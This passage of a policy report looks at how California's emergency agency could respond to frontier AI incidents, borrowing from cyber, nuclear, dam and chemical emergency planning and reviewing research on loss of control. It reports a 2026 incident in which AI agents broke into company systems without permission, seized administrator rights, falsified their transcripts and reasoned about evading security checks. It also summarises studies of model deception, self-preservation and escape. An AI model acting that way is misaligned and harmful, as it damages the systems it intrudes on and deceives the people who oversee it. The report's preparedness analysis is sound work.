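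The reporting procedure would be easier to copy. Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA within an hour after their main security team or IT department identifies an incident. They give their best estimate of the effects, the number of systems involved and a contact for follow-up questions, and they send corrections later. They can list the cause as "unknown", because CISA moved the analysis of causes to the end of the process to get the first notice sooner. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a severity rating.

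Cal OES can't shorten SB 53's 15-day deadline, but it could invite developers to send a voluntary one-hour notice, as in cyber incident response, and promise a quick reply.

### Plans written for AI

The federal government has tried to adapt cyber response to AI. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises the agency ran with companies, federal agencies and international participants. They were meant to go "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents" and show how government and industry could work together on AI security.

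CISA used the lessons in its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The playbook is mainly about how companies can voluntarily share information on attacks and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. It could help a state find the right contacts, but it isn't a plan for stopping a model that has escaped its developer's control. The playbook that Cal-CSIC must write under AB 979 has almost the same title, so it may well focus on information sharing too.

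CISA has also been revising the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out how federal agencies, states and companies work together in a major attack. CISA's draft (2024) divides the response into two phases. In the first, officials confirm a report and decide whether the incident is significant. In the second, they contain and repair the damage while investigators try to identify the culprit. The comment period on the draft has since closed. CISA promises further plans for specific issues, and frontier AI would be a reasonable candidate.

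The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) is more practical, but it addresses a different problem, state agencies' own use of AI. In its four scenarios, an employee pastes a citizen's complaint into a public chatbot, a fraud detector wrongly flags 50 benefit applications, an AI supplier has a data breach, and an agency trains a model on personal data without giving the required notice.

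The template gives an agency one hour for its first response, which includes preserving the evidence, classifying the incident and, if possible, stopping a system that is causing material harm. Within four hours, a team has to assess the scope and contain the problem. The agency then has up to 48 hours for most notifications, five business days to investigate, ten to make corrections and 20 to review what happened.

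Most of this would be useful in any AI playbook. The containment steps are to switch off access to the system, cancel the credentials that other software uses to reach it, or go back to an earlier version of the model that the agency has already checked. Staff must also keep the prompts and logs, which they might otherwise delete while trying to fix the problem.

The severity levels in Virginia ODGA's template would not suit Cal OES. Exposing the personal information of 100 people to an unauthorised AI system is enough for the most serious level. That makes sense for an agency protecting citizens' records, but it gives Cal OES no way to compare a privacy breach with an attack on the power grid. The template is also written for an agency that uses the AI system itself and can therefore switch it off.

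According to the governor's office, Newsom announced California's AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026 and ordered every state agency to name an AI Cybersecurity Officer. He also told officials to give local governments and infrastructure operators better access to advanced defences. If the new officers knew which models their agencies used and how to disconnect them, Cal OES could get that information with a few phone calls.

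### Less help from Washington

Many of these plans assume that federal specialists will be available. FEMA's 2023 guide, for instance, suggests the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center as a neutral partner for collecting information during an attack. The center has since lost its federal funding.

CISA is still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*. In its October 2026 strategy, the agency promises closer partnerships and sets a yearlong schedule for reviewing what it can do, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. The White House's proposed budget cut would make rebuilding harder. A $1 billion federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity is also near the end of its current funding, and Congress has not settled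 its long-term future.

The details of the budget and grants come from Newsom's office, which was criticising the Trump administration, and the cut is only proposed. But a state planner would be unwise to assume that CISA can send a team at short notice. California can probably replace some of this support, but smaller states may find that much harder.

### The developer's two roles

Responders to an ordinary cyberattack can often wait to identify the attacker, because the victim can close accounts and block traffic without knowing who it is. When the attacker is a frontier model, finding its developer may be the quickest way to stop the attack at its source, so attribution becomes part of containment. Identifying the developer took several days in July 2026, but a developer is more likely than a criminal gang to respond when contacted.

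Once the state has found the developer, it has to decide whether to investigate it, help it, or both. Federal plans separate the investigators who pursue an attacker from the specialists who help the affected organisation. In 2026, OpenAI was both the source of an attack and a victim of it, because its agents attacked its own infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's. Software companies face a milder version of this problem when hackers exploit their products, because the attack isn't usually running on their own computers.

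The state would need the developer's logs, its engineers and its ability to switch the model off, but the developer might be worried about lawsuits, its reputation and the loss of a valuable product. The developer could reasonably advise responders and do technical work while public officials decided when to warn people and what evidence to keep. FEMA's guide allows private companies to join the unified coordination group, but a company whose own model caused the emergency probably shouldn't help set priorities.

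Containment could also do a great deal of harm if many people use the model. Disconnecting a compromised server usually affects one organisation, but withdrawing a popular model could disrupt hospitals, utilities and emergency services uninvolved in the incident, perhaps including the people responding to it. Developers and planners need options short of a full shutdown, such as blocking one customer or preventing the model from running code. NIST's guidance also recommends considering how long a measure will last, which matters because hospitals might cope without a model for three hours but not for two weeks.

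### Using the same channels

Despite these differences, planners have good reason to send most early AI incidents through the existing cyber channels. The break-ins of 2026 all involved unauthorised access to computers, which cyber teams deal with every day. Hugging Face stopped the agents on its systems without knowing which model they ran on. Callers would also need to know that AI was involved to use a separate AI hotline, and they often won't know this at the start of an incident.

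This argument is convincing for the first few hours of a break-in but much weaker for incidents that don't involve one. If a model helps someone make a toxin, a cyber team watching network traffic would have no reason to notice, so Cal-CSIC would need to hear from the public health department as well.

Even in a break-in, the duty officer has to consider early on that an AI agent might be responsible. Otherwise, the state could spend days looking for a human attacker while the developer, who could stop the agent, doesn't know it is causing harm.

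## What can planners borrow from nuclear, dam and chemical emergencies?

Planners for nuclear plants, dams and chemical facilities know who runs each site, whereas cyber responders often start without knowing who caused an incident. The operator must by law prepare for failures and notify the authorities when one begins. The state doesn't run the facility and usually understands it less well than the operator, but it has to protect the people nearby. Cal OES is in much the same position with frontier developers.

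Nuclear, dam and chemical emergency systems all include some duties to warn the government before anyone is hurt, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a report afterwards. Early warning duties could carry over to AI fairly well, but evacuation zones and accident probabilities would not.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, sorts emergencies into four classes. The conditions below come from its *Emergency Classification*. "Guide levels" are the radiation doses at which federal guidance calls for protecting the public.

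| Class | Condition of the plant | Expected release | What the declaration starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may be declining, or there may be a security threat | None that requires action off site, unless safety systems get worse | Plant staff get ready and take the first steps |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially or could, or a security event threatens staff or equipment | Minimal, far below guide levels | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
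| Site area emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Below guide levels beyond the site boundary | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff take up their posts |
| General emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or soon will, or staff have lost physical control of the plant in a security event | Could exceed guide levels beyond the site | Protective actions for the public, chosen in advance |

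A nuclear plant can reach the highest emergency class before any radiation escapes, for example if attackers seize physical control of it. SB 53, by contrast, counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

Operators choose the class using emergency action levels, which are thresholds that staff can observe, such as a pressure reading inside the containment building. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, operators must agree on the first set with state and local governments, get the NRC's approval, and review the levels with those governments every year. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, has written a generic set that the NRC endorses, so plants don't have to write their own.

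Once instruments show that a nuclear plant has passed a threshold for declaring an emergency, the operator has 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare one. It may not delay the declaration in the hope of fixing the problem first. It must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the operator to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after those authorities, and no later than an hour after the declaration.

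State and local officials, not the company, decide whether to alert the public. The alert system should be able to reach people near the plant in about 15 minutes. If each step takes all the time allowed, residents could be warned about 45 minutes after the first abnormal reading.

Officials have already worked out what to tell people who live near a nuclear plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.47 Emergency plans* generally sets a zone of about 10 miles around a plant, where the main danger is the radioactive plume, and another of about 50 miles, where the main danger is contaminated food. Within the smaller zone, officials can tell people to evacuate or shelter indoors, and can supplement either measure with potassium iodide tablets, which protect the thyroid. The operator gives the state its estimates of how long an evacuation would take.

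State plans must rely on information from the plant's operator to decide the minimum first measures off site. This puts a lot of trust in a company that may have caused the accident, but the NRC has ways to check. In an emergency, a data link sends selected readings from the plant's computers directly to the NRC. A new reactor also can't get a full operating licence unless the NRC finds reasonable assurance that people can and will be protected. The NRC considers FEMA's review of state and local plans when making that finding, so a company's licence depends partly on how well state and local governments have prepared. If the state or county refuses to take part, the company can try to show that its own plan would be adequate.

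Every two years, a nuclear plant's operator and the outside authorities with a role in its emergency plan rehearse the plan together. The scenarios must not let participants guess the right response in advance. Over eight years, they have to include an attack on the plant, a rapid escalation to one of the top two emergency classes, and an event with little or no radioactive release. If an exercise doesn't test the plan satisfactorily, the NRC can require another.

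These rehearsals matter because most real events are small. The NRC counted seven unusual events at power reactors in 2020. Two of them probably would not have required a declaration if their sites had used the latest version of the industry's thresholds. According to NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, no US plant has declared a general emergency since the government set the criteria after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

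Operators must also report some events that are not emergencies. They must tell the NRC within eight hours if a plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly reduces safety, and within four hours if they plan a news release or notify another government agency about a safety or environmental matter. During an event, they must immediately report any plant behaviour they do not understand.

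The four-hour rule would be easy to adapt for AI because nobody has to estimate a risk to apply it. Under a similar rule in California, OpenAI would have had to notify Cal OES about Hugging Face because it had notified the EU authorities, whether or not OpenAI or Cal OES thought the event met the threshold for a critical safety incident.

### Dams

California's rules for dams may be the closest model for AI, because Cal OES already helps run them. A 2017 law requires owners of state-regulated dams to prepare emergency action plans unless the state considers the dam low hazard. Under section 6160 of the California Water Code, the Department of Water Resources can change a dam's hazard class if the population, infrastructure or land use downstream changes. A well-built dam can therefore be classed as high hazard because a city lies below it.

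The owner starts with an inundation map, which shows the flooding that could follow if the dam or one of its critical structures failed. The department's Division of Safety of Dams approves the map, and Cal OES approves the plan based on it, as the Division of Safety of Dams' *Inundation Maps* explains. In this way, engineers check the technical part and emergency managers check the response. According to Cal OES's *Dam Safety Planning Information Sheet 1* (2025), a plan must contain at least:

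- notification flowcharts and contact details
- the response process
- the roles of the owner and the affected jurisdictions
- preparedness activities and an exercise schedule
- the approved maps
- any other information that could affect life or property

Local responders see the plan before Cal OES approves it. The owner has to contact the emergency manager, police and fire department of each affected city and county, as well as the National Weather Service and several state agencies. If the water would reach a major highway, the owner also has to contact the Highway Patrol. Each agency confirms its responsibilities and the emergency levels at which it wants to be called. Cal OES's *Dam Safety Planning* says that the agency may ask owners for proof of this outreach, such as emails, and that the outreach can be no more than two years old when the agency approves the plan.

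The owner then sends the approved plan to the appropriate agencies. Cities and counties can use it to write their own evacuation procedures. The 2021 text of section 8589.5 of the California Government Code lists what those procedures should cover, including routes, shelters, transport for people without cars, and buildings on high ground that don't need to be evacuated. It also requires the owner to hold a notification exercise every year with any local public safety agencies that want to take part. The exercise mainly checks that the telephone numbers and procedures still work.

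The state has several ways to make owners cooperate. The Water Code text published by FindLaw gives Cal OES 60 days to review a plan and lets it send the plan back for changes. The owner of a new or enlarged dam that needs a plan can't get permission to store the extra water until the Department of Water Resources has approved the map and the owner has submitted the plan. If an owner ignores an order to produce an acceptable plan, the department writes one and recovers the cost from the owner, under the California Code of Regulations' *Department Preparation of an Emergency Action Plan; Reimbursement by Dam Owner*.

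Dam owners have to update their emergency plans at least every ten years, or sooner if the dam or the area downstream changes significantly. Ten years would be too long for AI, but a developer could similarly update its plan whenever it released a much more capable model or began using one internally.

### Chemical facilities

California requires anyone responsible for a significant release of a hazardous material to report it immediately. They must call the Cal OES State Warning Center and either the local hazardous materials agency or 911. Cal OES's *Spill Release Reporting* states that the duty also covers threatened releases.

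The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Spill / Release Notification* guidance defines a threatened release as a condition that creates a substantial probability of harm and makes immediate action reasonably necessary. A failing valve on a chlorine tank would presumably qualify, even if no gas had escaped.

On the first call, the caller must give their name, the exact location, the material, an estimate of the quantity and, if known, the hazards. They do not have to explain the cause. They may delay the call only if calling would interfere with controlling the release or treating the injured.

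The law leaves "significant" undefined so that local agencies can interpret it, and the fire department tells companies, "If in doubt, report the release." Extra calls are little burden because each takes a few minutes. SB 53's reference to "materially increased" risk is similarly unclear, but a developer deciding whether to file a report has much more reason to ask its lawyers first.

Cal OES also has less to decide when it receives a spill report than when it receives an AI incident report. Section 8589.7 of the California Government Code makes it the state's central point for spill reports and lists whom it must immediately inform, such as the State Fire Marshal for a pipeline fire or the regional water quality board for sewage in a river. A caller is not liable if Cal OES fails to pass the message on. SB 53, by contrast, doesn't require Cal OES to tell anyone promptly.

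Facilities that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous substances must also file a risk management plan. CalEPA, the state's environmental agency, says in *California Accidental Release Prevention Program* that the plan covers the facility's accident history, possible effects off site, emergency response programme and coordination with local responders. Owners have to analyse both a worst-case release and a more likely one, according to the State of Oregon's summary of California's requirements. Local agencies run the programme, and the requirements are stricter for processes that are more complex, have caused accidents before or could do more harm off site.

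Chemical regulation makes more information public than SB 53 does. Cal OES publishes lists of reported spills going back to 1993, and Kern County Environmental Health's *Program Levels* invites residents to request facilities' risk plans. Dam owners' plans are more private, although the flood maps are public. A similar division between public and private information might suit AI, since the public could see which services depend on a model without learning how to attack those services.

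Federal chemical law also keeps the number of reports down. A facility that continuously releases a substance above the reporting limit can report the release once, follow up on the first anniversary, and after that report only statistically significant increases. An AI developer could likewise report a known kind of minor rule-breaking once, and again only if it became more common or more serious.

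### Reporting before the harm

The three systems differ in detail, but in each one the operator looks for observable signs that determine whom it calls and what happens next. Nobody has to prove that the operator was at fault or that a catastrophe was foreseeable.

| | Nuclear plant | Dam | Chemical facility | Frontier developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest event that requires a call | Possible decline in safety | An emergency level in the owner's plan | Threatened release | Usually death, injury or catastrophe; some cases of deception |
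| Time to notify | 15 minutes after declaring | Set by the plan | Immediately | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk |
| Who reviews the emergency plan | NRC and FEMA | Cal OES | Local agency | No state approval required |
| Joint rehearsal | Every two years | Notification exercise every year | Plan must cover coordination with local responders | None required |

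The Hugging Face attack suggests how an earlier trigger could have helped. If California had required developers to call whenever agents took administrator rights over their systems without permission, with nuclear-style deadlines, Cal OES could have known on 27 June. That was the day of OpenAI's security alert, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. Replacing the compromised package store in July would not have removed the duty to report.

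It is less clear what the state would have done with the information. It could at least have questioned OpenAI before the tests resumed, and a company that expects such questions may investigate more thoroughly. But declaring a nuclear emergency sets off actions that people have already chosen and practised. An AI trigger would achieve much less if the official who was notified had no instructions.

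### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers understand fairly well how a broken pump can lead to a damaged reactor core, and rising temperature or pressure helps them judge how far an accident has progressed. Nobody can track a frontier model's progress toward a dangerous failure in the same way. For example, no gauge would have shown the mistaken belief about scoring that helped lead OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

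Triggers for AI would therefore have to rely mostly on what a model has done, such as entering a forbidden system, taking someone's password or switching off a monitor. These actions are observable, but triggers based on them may come late, since the agents at Hugging Face got deep into its systems in less than a day. Reactor instruments can fail, but an AI agent might deliberately hide what it is doing, so a trigger shouldn't depend only on the agent's own transcripts.

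Reactor operators can draw on long operating records to estimate how likely different accidents are. Companies with the newer combined licences, which cover both building and running a plant, must maintain such an estimate, called a probabilistic risk assessment, and upgrade it every four years. A frontier model has no comparable record, and its successor may behave differently, so any figure for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control would be mostly judgement.

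Much emergency planning doesn't depend on knowing how likely an accident is. A dam owner has to show which streets would flood if the dam failed, however unlikely that is. The worst-case analysis for a chemical plant works in a similar way. Planners could ask an AI developer to assume that its model has escaped or been stolen, and then explain what the company could still stop and whom it would call.

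Evacuation zones transfer worst to AI incidents. An agent running in a Texas data centre could disable a water plant in California, and moving people ten miles from the developer's office would not protect them. The closest equivalent to a dam's inundation map would be a state inventory of essential services and the AI models they use. Developers could supply part of it from their customer records, but many organisations buy AI through other software companies and may not appear in those records.

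Such a list would help if a widely used model malfunctioned or the developer had to withdraw it. It would help much less with an escaped agent or a stolen model, which could attack organisations that had never bought the product. In those cases, the state would need to reach every operator of an essential service quickly, and those operators would have to take most of the first protective steps. Most residents might have nothing useful to do, so a general alarm could frighten them for no benefit.

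A nuclear operator also knows which states and counties to call. An AI developer has customers in every state, and the state in danger may not be the one where it has its office. Cal OES could take the first call and pass it on, as it does with spills, if the law clearly allowed it to share reports with other states. Cal OES would also need to act on calls from victims, because a developer may not know that it is responsible.

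### Adapting the operator's plan

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) draws lessons for AI from energy and consumer products. It favours using companies' expertise and setting up strong independent checks on their safety claims. The nuclear system does both. SB 53 relies much more on the companies than on independent checks, and a state that copied only the nuclear duty to trust the operator's first assessment would worsen this imbalance.

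Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that existing authorities could deal with some reported harms without new AI-specific powers. The State Warning Center is a good candidate because it already takes urgent calls from companies about hazards that Cal OES doesn't control. Developers could call it voluntarily now, but requiring them to call before harm occurs would take a new law.

The practice of filing an emergency plan with Cal OES should transfer well to AI. The plan could name the people who can stop each model, list the triggers for calling the state, and describe the developer's response in the first few hours. The dam rules show that Cal OES can review such a plan without running the facility. But Cal OES has the Division of Safety of Dams to check the engineering of dams, and it has no equivalent for AI. It could therefore confirm that a developer had named someone to shut down a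 model, but not that the shutdown would work.

The state also has less leverage over developers than over dam owners. It can refuse to let a new dam store water, but a company doesn't need a California licence to train or run a frontier model. The legislature could instead copy the rule that lets the state write a missing plan and charge the owner, although officials would struggle to write a useful plan without the company's help.

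A less prescriptive approach might suit AI better than the detailed nuclear rules. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed making performance-based emergency planning available for all types of reactor, along with more flexible planning zones. Performance-based rules require operators to show that they can achieve a result, but give them more freedom in how they achieve it. A state could require a developer to prove in a drill that it can reach Cal OES within an hour and find every copy of a model it is running, without specifying what equipment or staff to use.

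Planners could start with a version of the yearly dam exercise, since it would cost the least. A developer would call the State Warning Center to report a fictional incident, Cal OES would call the organisations that needed a warning, and both would note which numbers no longer worked. Once the calls went through, a full exercise with hospitals and utilities could follow.

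## What response plans have researchers proposed for loss of control?

Since 2024, researchers have published several plans for judging how serious an incident is and stopping it after a developer reports losing control of a model. Nearly all are for national governments. Most focus more on preventing or detecting loss of control than on ending it, and they leave little for a state emergency agency to do.

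### The early case for federal planning

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies as it does for terrorism and pandemics, even without knowing exactly what will happen or when. The paper presents three scenarios and examines how the government would find out about each, what it could do, and where it would fall short.

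In the first scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its AI research about tenfold. The safety staff ask for a pause, but the leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. The system comes to design most of its own security measures, which few researchers understand, and eventually escapes human control. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a similar model and runs it without adequate safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights after safety tests, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, which makes biological weapons easier to develop.

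Wasil and colleagues propose a response plan only for the first scenario. Within 48 hours, the federal government would halt development of the system, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. For the other two scenarios, they concentrate on prevention, because nobody can take back weights that other people have copied. That focus is reasonable for a security official, but an emergency manager would still have to deal with the outbreak in the third scenario.

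They also describe how a warning could get lost inside the government. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security threat. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline with specially trained staff, inspectors based inside the companies, a federal AI emergency preparedness office, and regular drills. They want written plans with triggers, flowcharts and contact details, and cite the example of the Department of Transportation's emergency response guidebook, which firefighters use at chemical spills.

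The country has since put parts of this in place, mostly through state law. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. SB 53's reporting and whistleblower rules now fill part of that gap. METR's investigation at OpenAI resembled an inspection, but it happened only because the company invited it. The White House has only begun to design a process for disclosing incidents.

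### Why preparedness lags behind prevention

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect how organisations would work together after one. This is partly because a company that slows development or pays for standby staff bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to leave the work to others.

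Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Similarly, AI companies and governments disagree about where the danger begins, and they don't know what the others would do in a crisis.

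Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing the actions they would take in a given scenario, the triggers for those actions, and the resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between plans. For example, a hospital might plan to rely on a cloud service that the provider plans to switch off.

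This argument is theoretical, but the events of July 2026 support it. Hugging Face and OpenAI spent several days investigating the same incident without knowing it was the same one. The registry might be difficult to set up, because companies like flexibility and regulators could hold them to a detailed plan. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with easier access to government contracts or publicly funded computing power.

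### RAND on detection, escalation and containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Officials could easily disagree about what is "adequate" or "potentially catastrophic".

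They point to research in which advanced models showed signs of deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. They conclude that loss of control is increasingly plausible and that governments have no common way to analyse or respond to it.

Detecting loss of control depends mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and people can modify a publicly available model without anyone watching. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, agreed criteria for detecting it, better standard tests, and government tracking of computing resources.

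Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Two months later, California adopted versions of both government measures. Somani and colleagues direct most of their advice to governments and developers as groups, and do not specify which official would declare an emergency.

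The researchers consider firewalls and other ordinary security tools essential but warn that they may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They therefore recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible measures, and they call for more research on containment. The speed of the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers might have only hours to use these measures.

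### How serious is a loss of control?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) try to supply part of the missing definition in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a paper for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They show that existing definitions differ widely. The EU's Code of Practice refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this would cover a coding assistant that wiped a company's database after its user told it not to change anything. The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report would exclude that case because it covered only situations with no clear path to regaining control.

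They propose three degrees:

- Deviation, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain
- Bounded loss of control, which causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost, but not impossible
- Strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They took about half of these estimates from existing research on similar disasters and made rough calculations for the rest.

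They then placed the 12 scenarios on a scale from 0, for $1 of damage, to 100, for $550 trillion. The scale is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in damage therefore adds about seven points. Stix and colleagues set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. They started with a 2011 federal risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. All 12 scenarios were above the line, with the least damaging at about $30 billion. Eight were bounded, including power failures, pandemics and a war, and the other four ended in human extinction.

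Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop, but they use the same dollar estimate for both. Every scenario therefore falls on a diagonal line. The graph can't show a stolen model that does little damage at first but is almost impossible to shut down, a case emergency planners would want to know about. They acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect measure and list such cases as a subject for further research.

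They also argue that smaller events shouldn't count as loss of control, partly because none of the concrete scenarios fell below $1.4 billion. This is weak evidence, since people who write about AI catastrophes tend to choose large ones.

A state might prefer a lower threshold anyway. The same federal assessment used a $100 million threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. A runaway agent that caused $800 million in losses would be a deviation on Apollo's scale, even though the federal assessment would count a flood with the same losses as a national-level event.

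The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level warning scale that gives more weight to behaviour than Stix and colleagues' scale does. Signs of Level 4, the second highest, include strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack arguably showed both, because some agents falsified their transcripts and others broke into a company's systems. But Stix and colleagues would class it as a deviation, because there is no sign of losses near $1.4 billion. The scales measure different things, and a duty officer would need to know both how much damage an incident had done and what it suggested about the next one. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse incidents, but leave open how to recognise them.

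### Limiting what an AI system can reach

Researchers don't agree on which abilities would make a model capable of escaping control. Stix and colleagues therefore suggest managing three things outside the model:

- The deployment context is where an organisation uses the system and for what. A military might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to select targets, and only the second use is high-stakes.
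- Affordances are the resources the system can use to affect the world, such as email, internet access or the ability to run code.
- Permissions are what the system may do with those resources. It might be able to read a social media site but not post on it.

Stix and colleagues recommend that organisations ask, for each affordance, whether the task needs it and what else the system could do with it, then grant only the permissions the task requires. For instance, an agent that schedules maintenance for a water utility may need to read the pump data but does not need to control the pumps. They also recommend checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems, and they would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

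OpenAI's package store shows how difficult this can be. Few reviewers would have predicted that agents would turn it into a message board. But reviewers could have asked what would happen if agents took over the store, and whether agents could use it to get online.

Stix and colleagues expect such limits to erode, because companies and governments will gain a lot from giving AI systems more access. They foresee a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction. Since nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction, they conclude that society should assume a loss of control will eventually happen.

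This conclusion depends heavily on the yearly chance of a disaster, which they do not estimate. A 1% chance each year would add up to about 39% over 50 years, while a 0.01% chance would add up to about 0.5%. Planning may be worthwhile in both cases, but a state could justify spending far more in the first.

The paper calls its advice a playbook, but the advice is mainly about prevention. It says governments need wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, and leaves the contents of those plans to others.

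### Stopping a system that is already out of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers the response itself in much more detail. It starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which counts an incident as loss of control if nobody controls the AI systems involved and people could regain control only at very great cost, or not at all.

A response plan is useless if control cannot be regained, so governments have to prevent such situations. Gruetzemacher proposes safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get around. For example, people should always be able to shut down large power systems by hand, whatever the software does. He argues that enough of these safeguards would make regaining control possible, though very costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

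He divides the very costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. For this he recommends circuit breakers, which automatically interrupt the activity when it passes a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. In an adversarial case, where an AI system deliberately resists human control, officials would authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

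Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they affect:

- Class 0 measures are local, such as isolating one system or, at most, one data centre.
- Class 1 measures significantly restrict infrastructure, for example by shutting down groups of data centres or parts of a network.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity, and would themselves be catastrophic.

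Containment stops the harm only temporarily, and the incident may start again if officials restore networks before removing the threat. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in July, when agents regained access to its systems.

The plan does not explain how to detect an incident or verify what is happening, although its main choices depend on both. Officials would need to know whether they were dealing with an accident or an adversary, and the agents at Hugging Face were not clearly either. They did not appear to aim to escape human control, but they did reason about how to evade security checks. A Class 2 shutdown would require extremely high confidence, which Gruetzemacher concedes may be hard to reach quickly.

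Circuit breakers also seem poorly suited to one of his own examples of accidental loss of control, in which people become so dependent on AI over many years that they can no longer switch it off. There may be no sudden change to trigger them. He acknowledges other gaps, including unclear boundaries between the classes and no plan for the international cooperation that a system running in several countries would require.

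### China's emergency planning for AI

China has gone further than these proposals in one respect by including AI in its national emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level.

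Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considered how this could work for the most serious incidents, which they expect would kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. China's emergency system, known as "One Plan, Three Systems", combines emergency plans with the institutions, procedures and laws needed to carry them out. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest AI measures for each:

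| Phase | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one triggers, share information about threats, and open direct channels to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests from users; cloud providers look for models copying themselves |
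| Response and rescue | Developers fix the problem, restrict or suspend the model, and report to the authorities; cloud providers cut off its computing power |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Developers investigate without assigning blame and update their policies; companies and agencies rehearse past incidents and near misses |

They would let a developer suspend access inside the company as well as for the public. This matters for unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They also suggest that companies could call on outside experts vetted in advance, so the response would depend less on the developer's own staff.

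The proposal relies most on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which AI companies elsewhere already use in their safety policies. Companies' commitments to these policies have been fragile. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies, but eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Capability thresholds may also miss a failure like OpenAI's, where the clearest warning signs were in the agents' behavior.

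China's official guidance is more detailed but has a different focus. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, released emergency response guidelines for generative AI on 22 September 2025, according to Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, based on the importance of the service or data affected, the business losses, and the harm to society. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, escalation procedures and drills. The newsletter AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the next.

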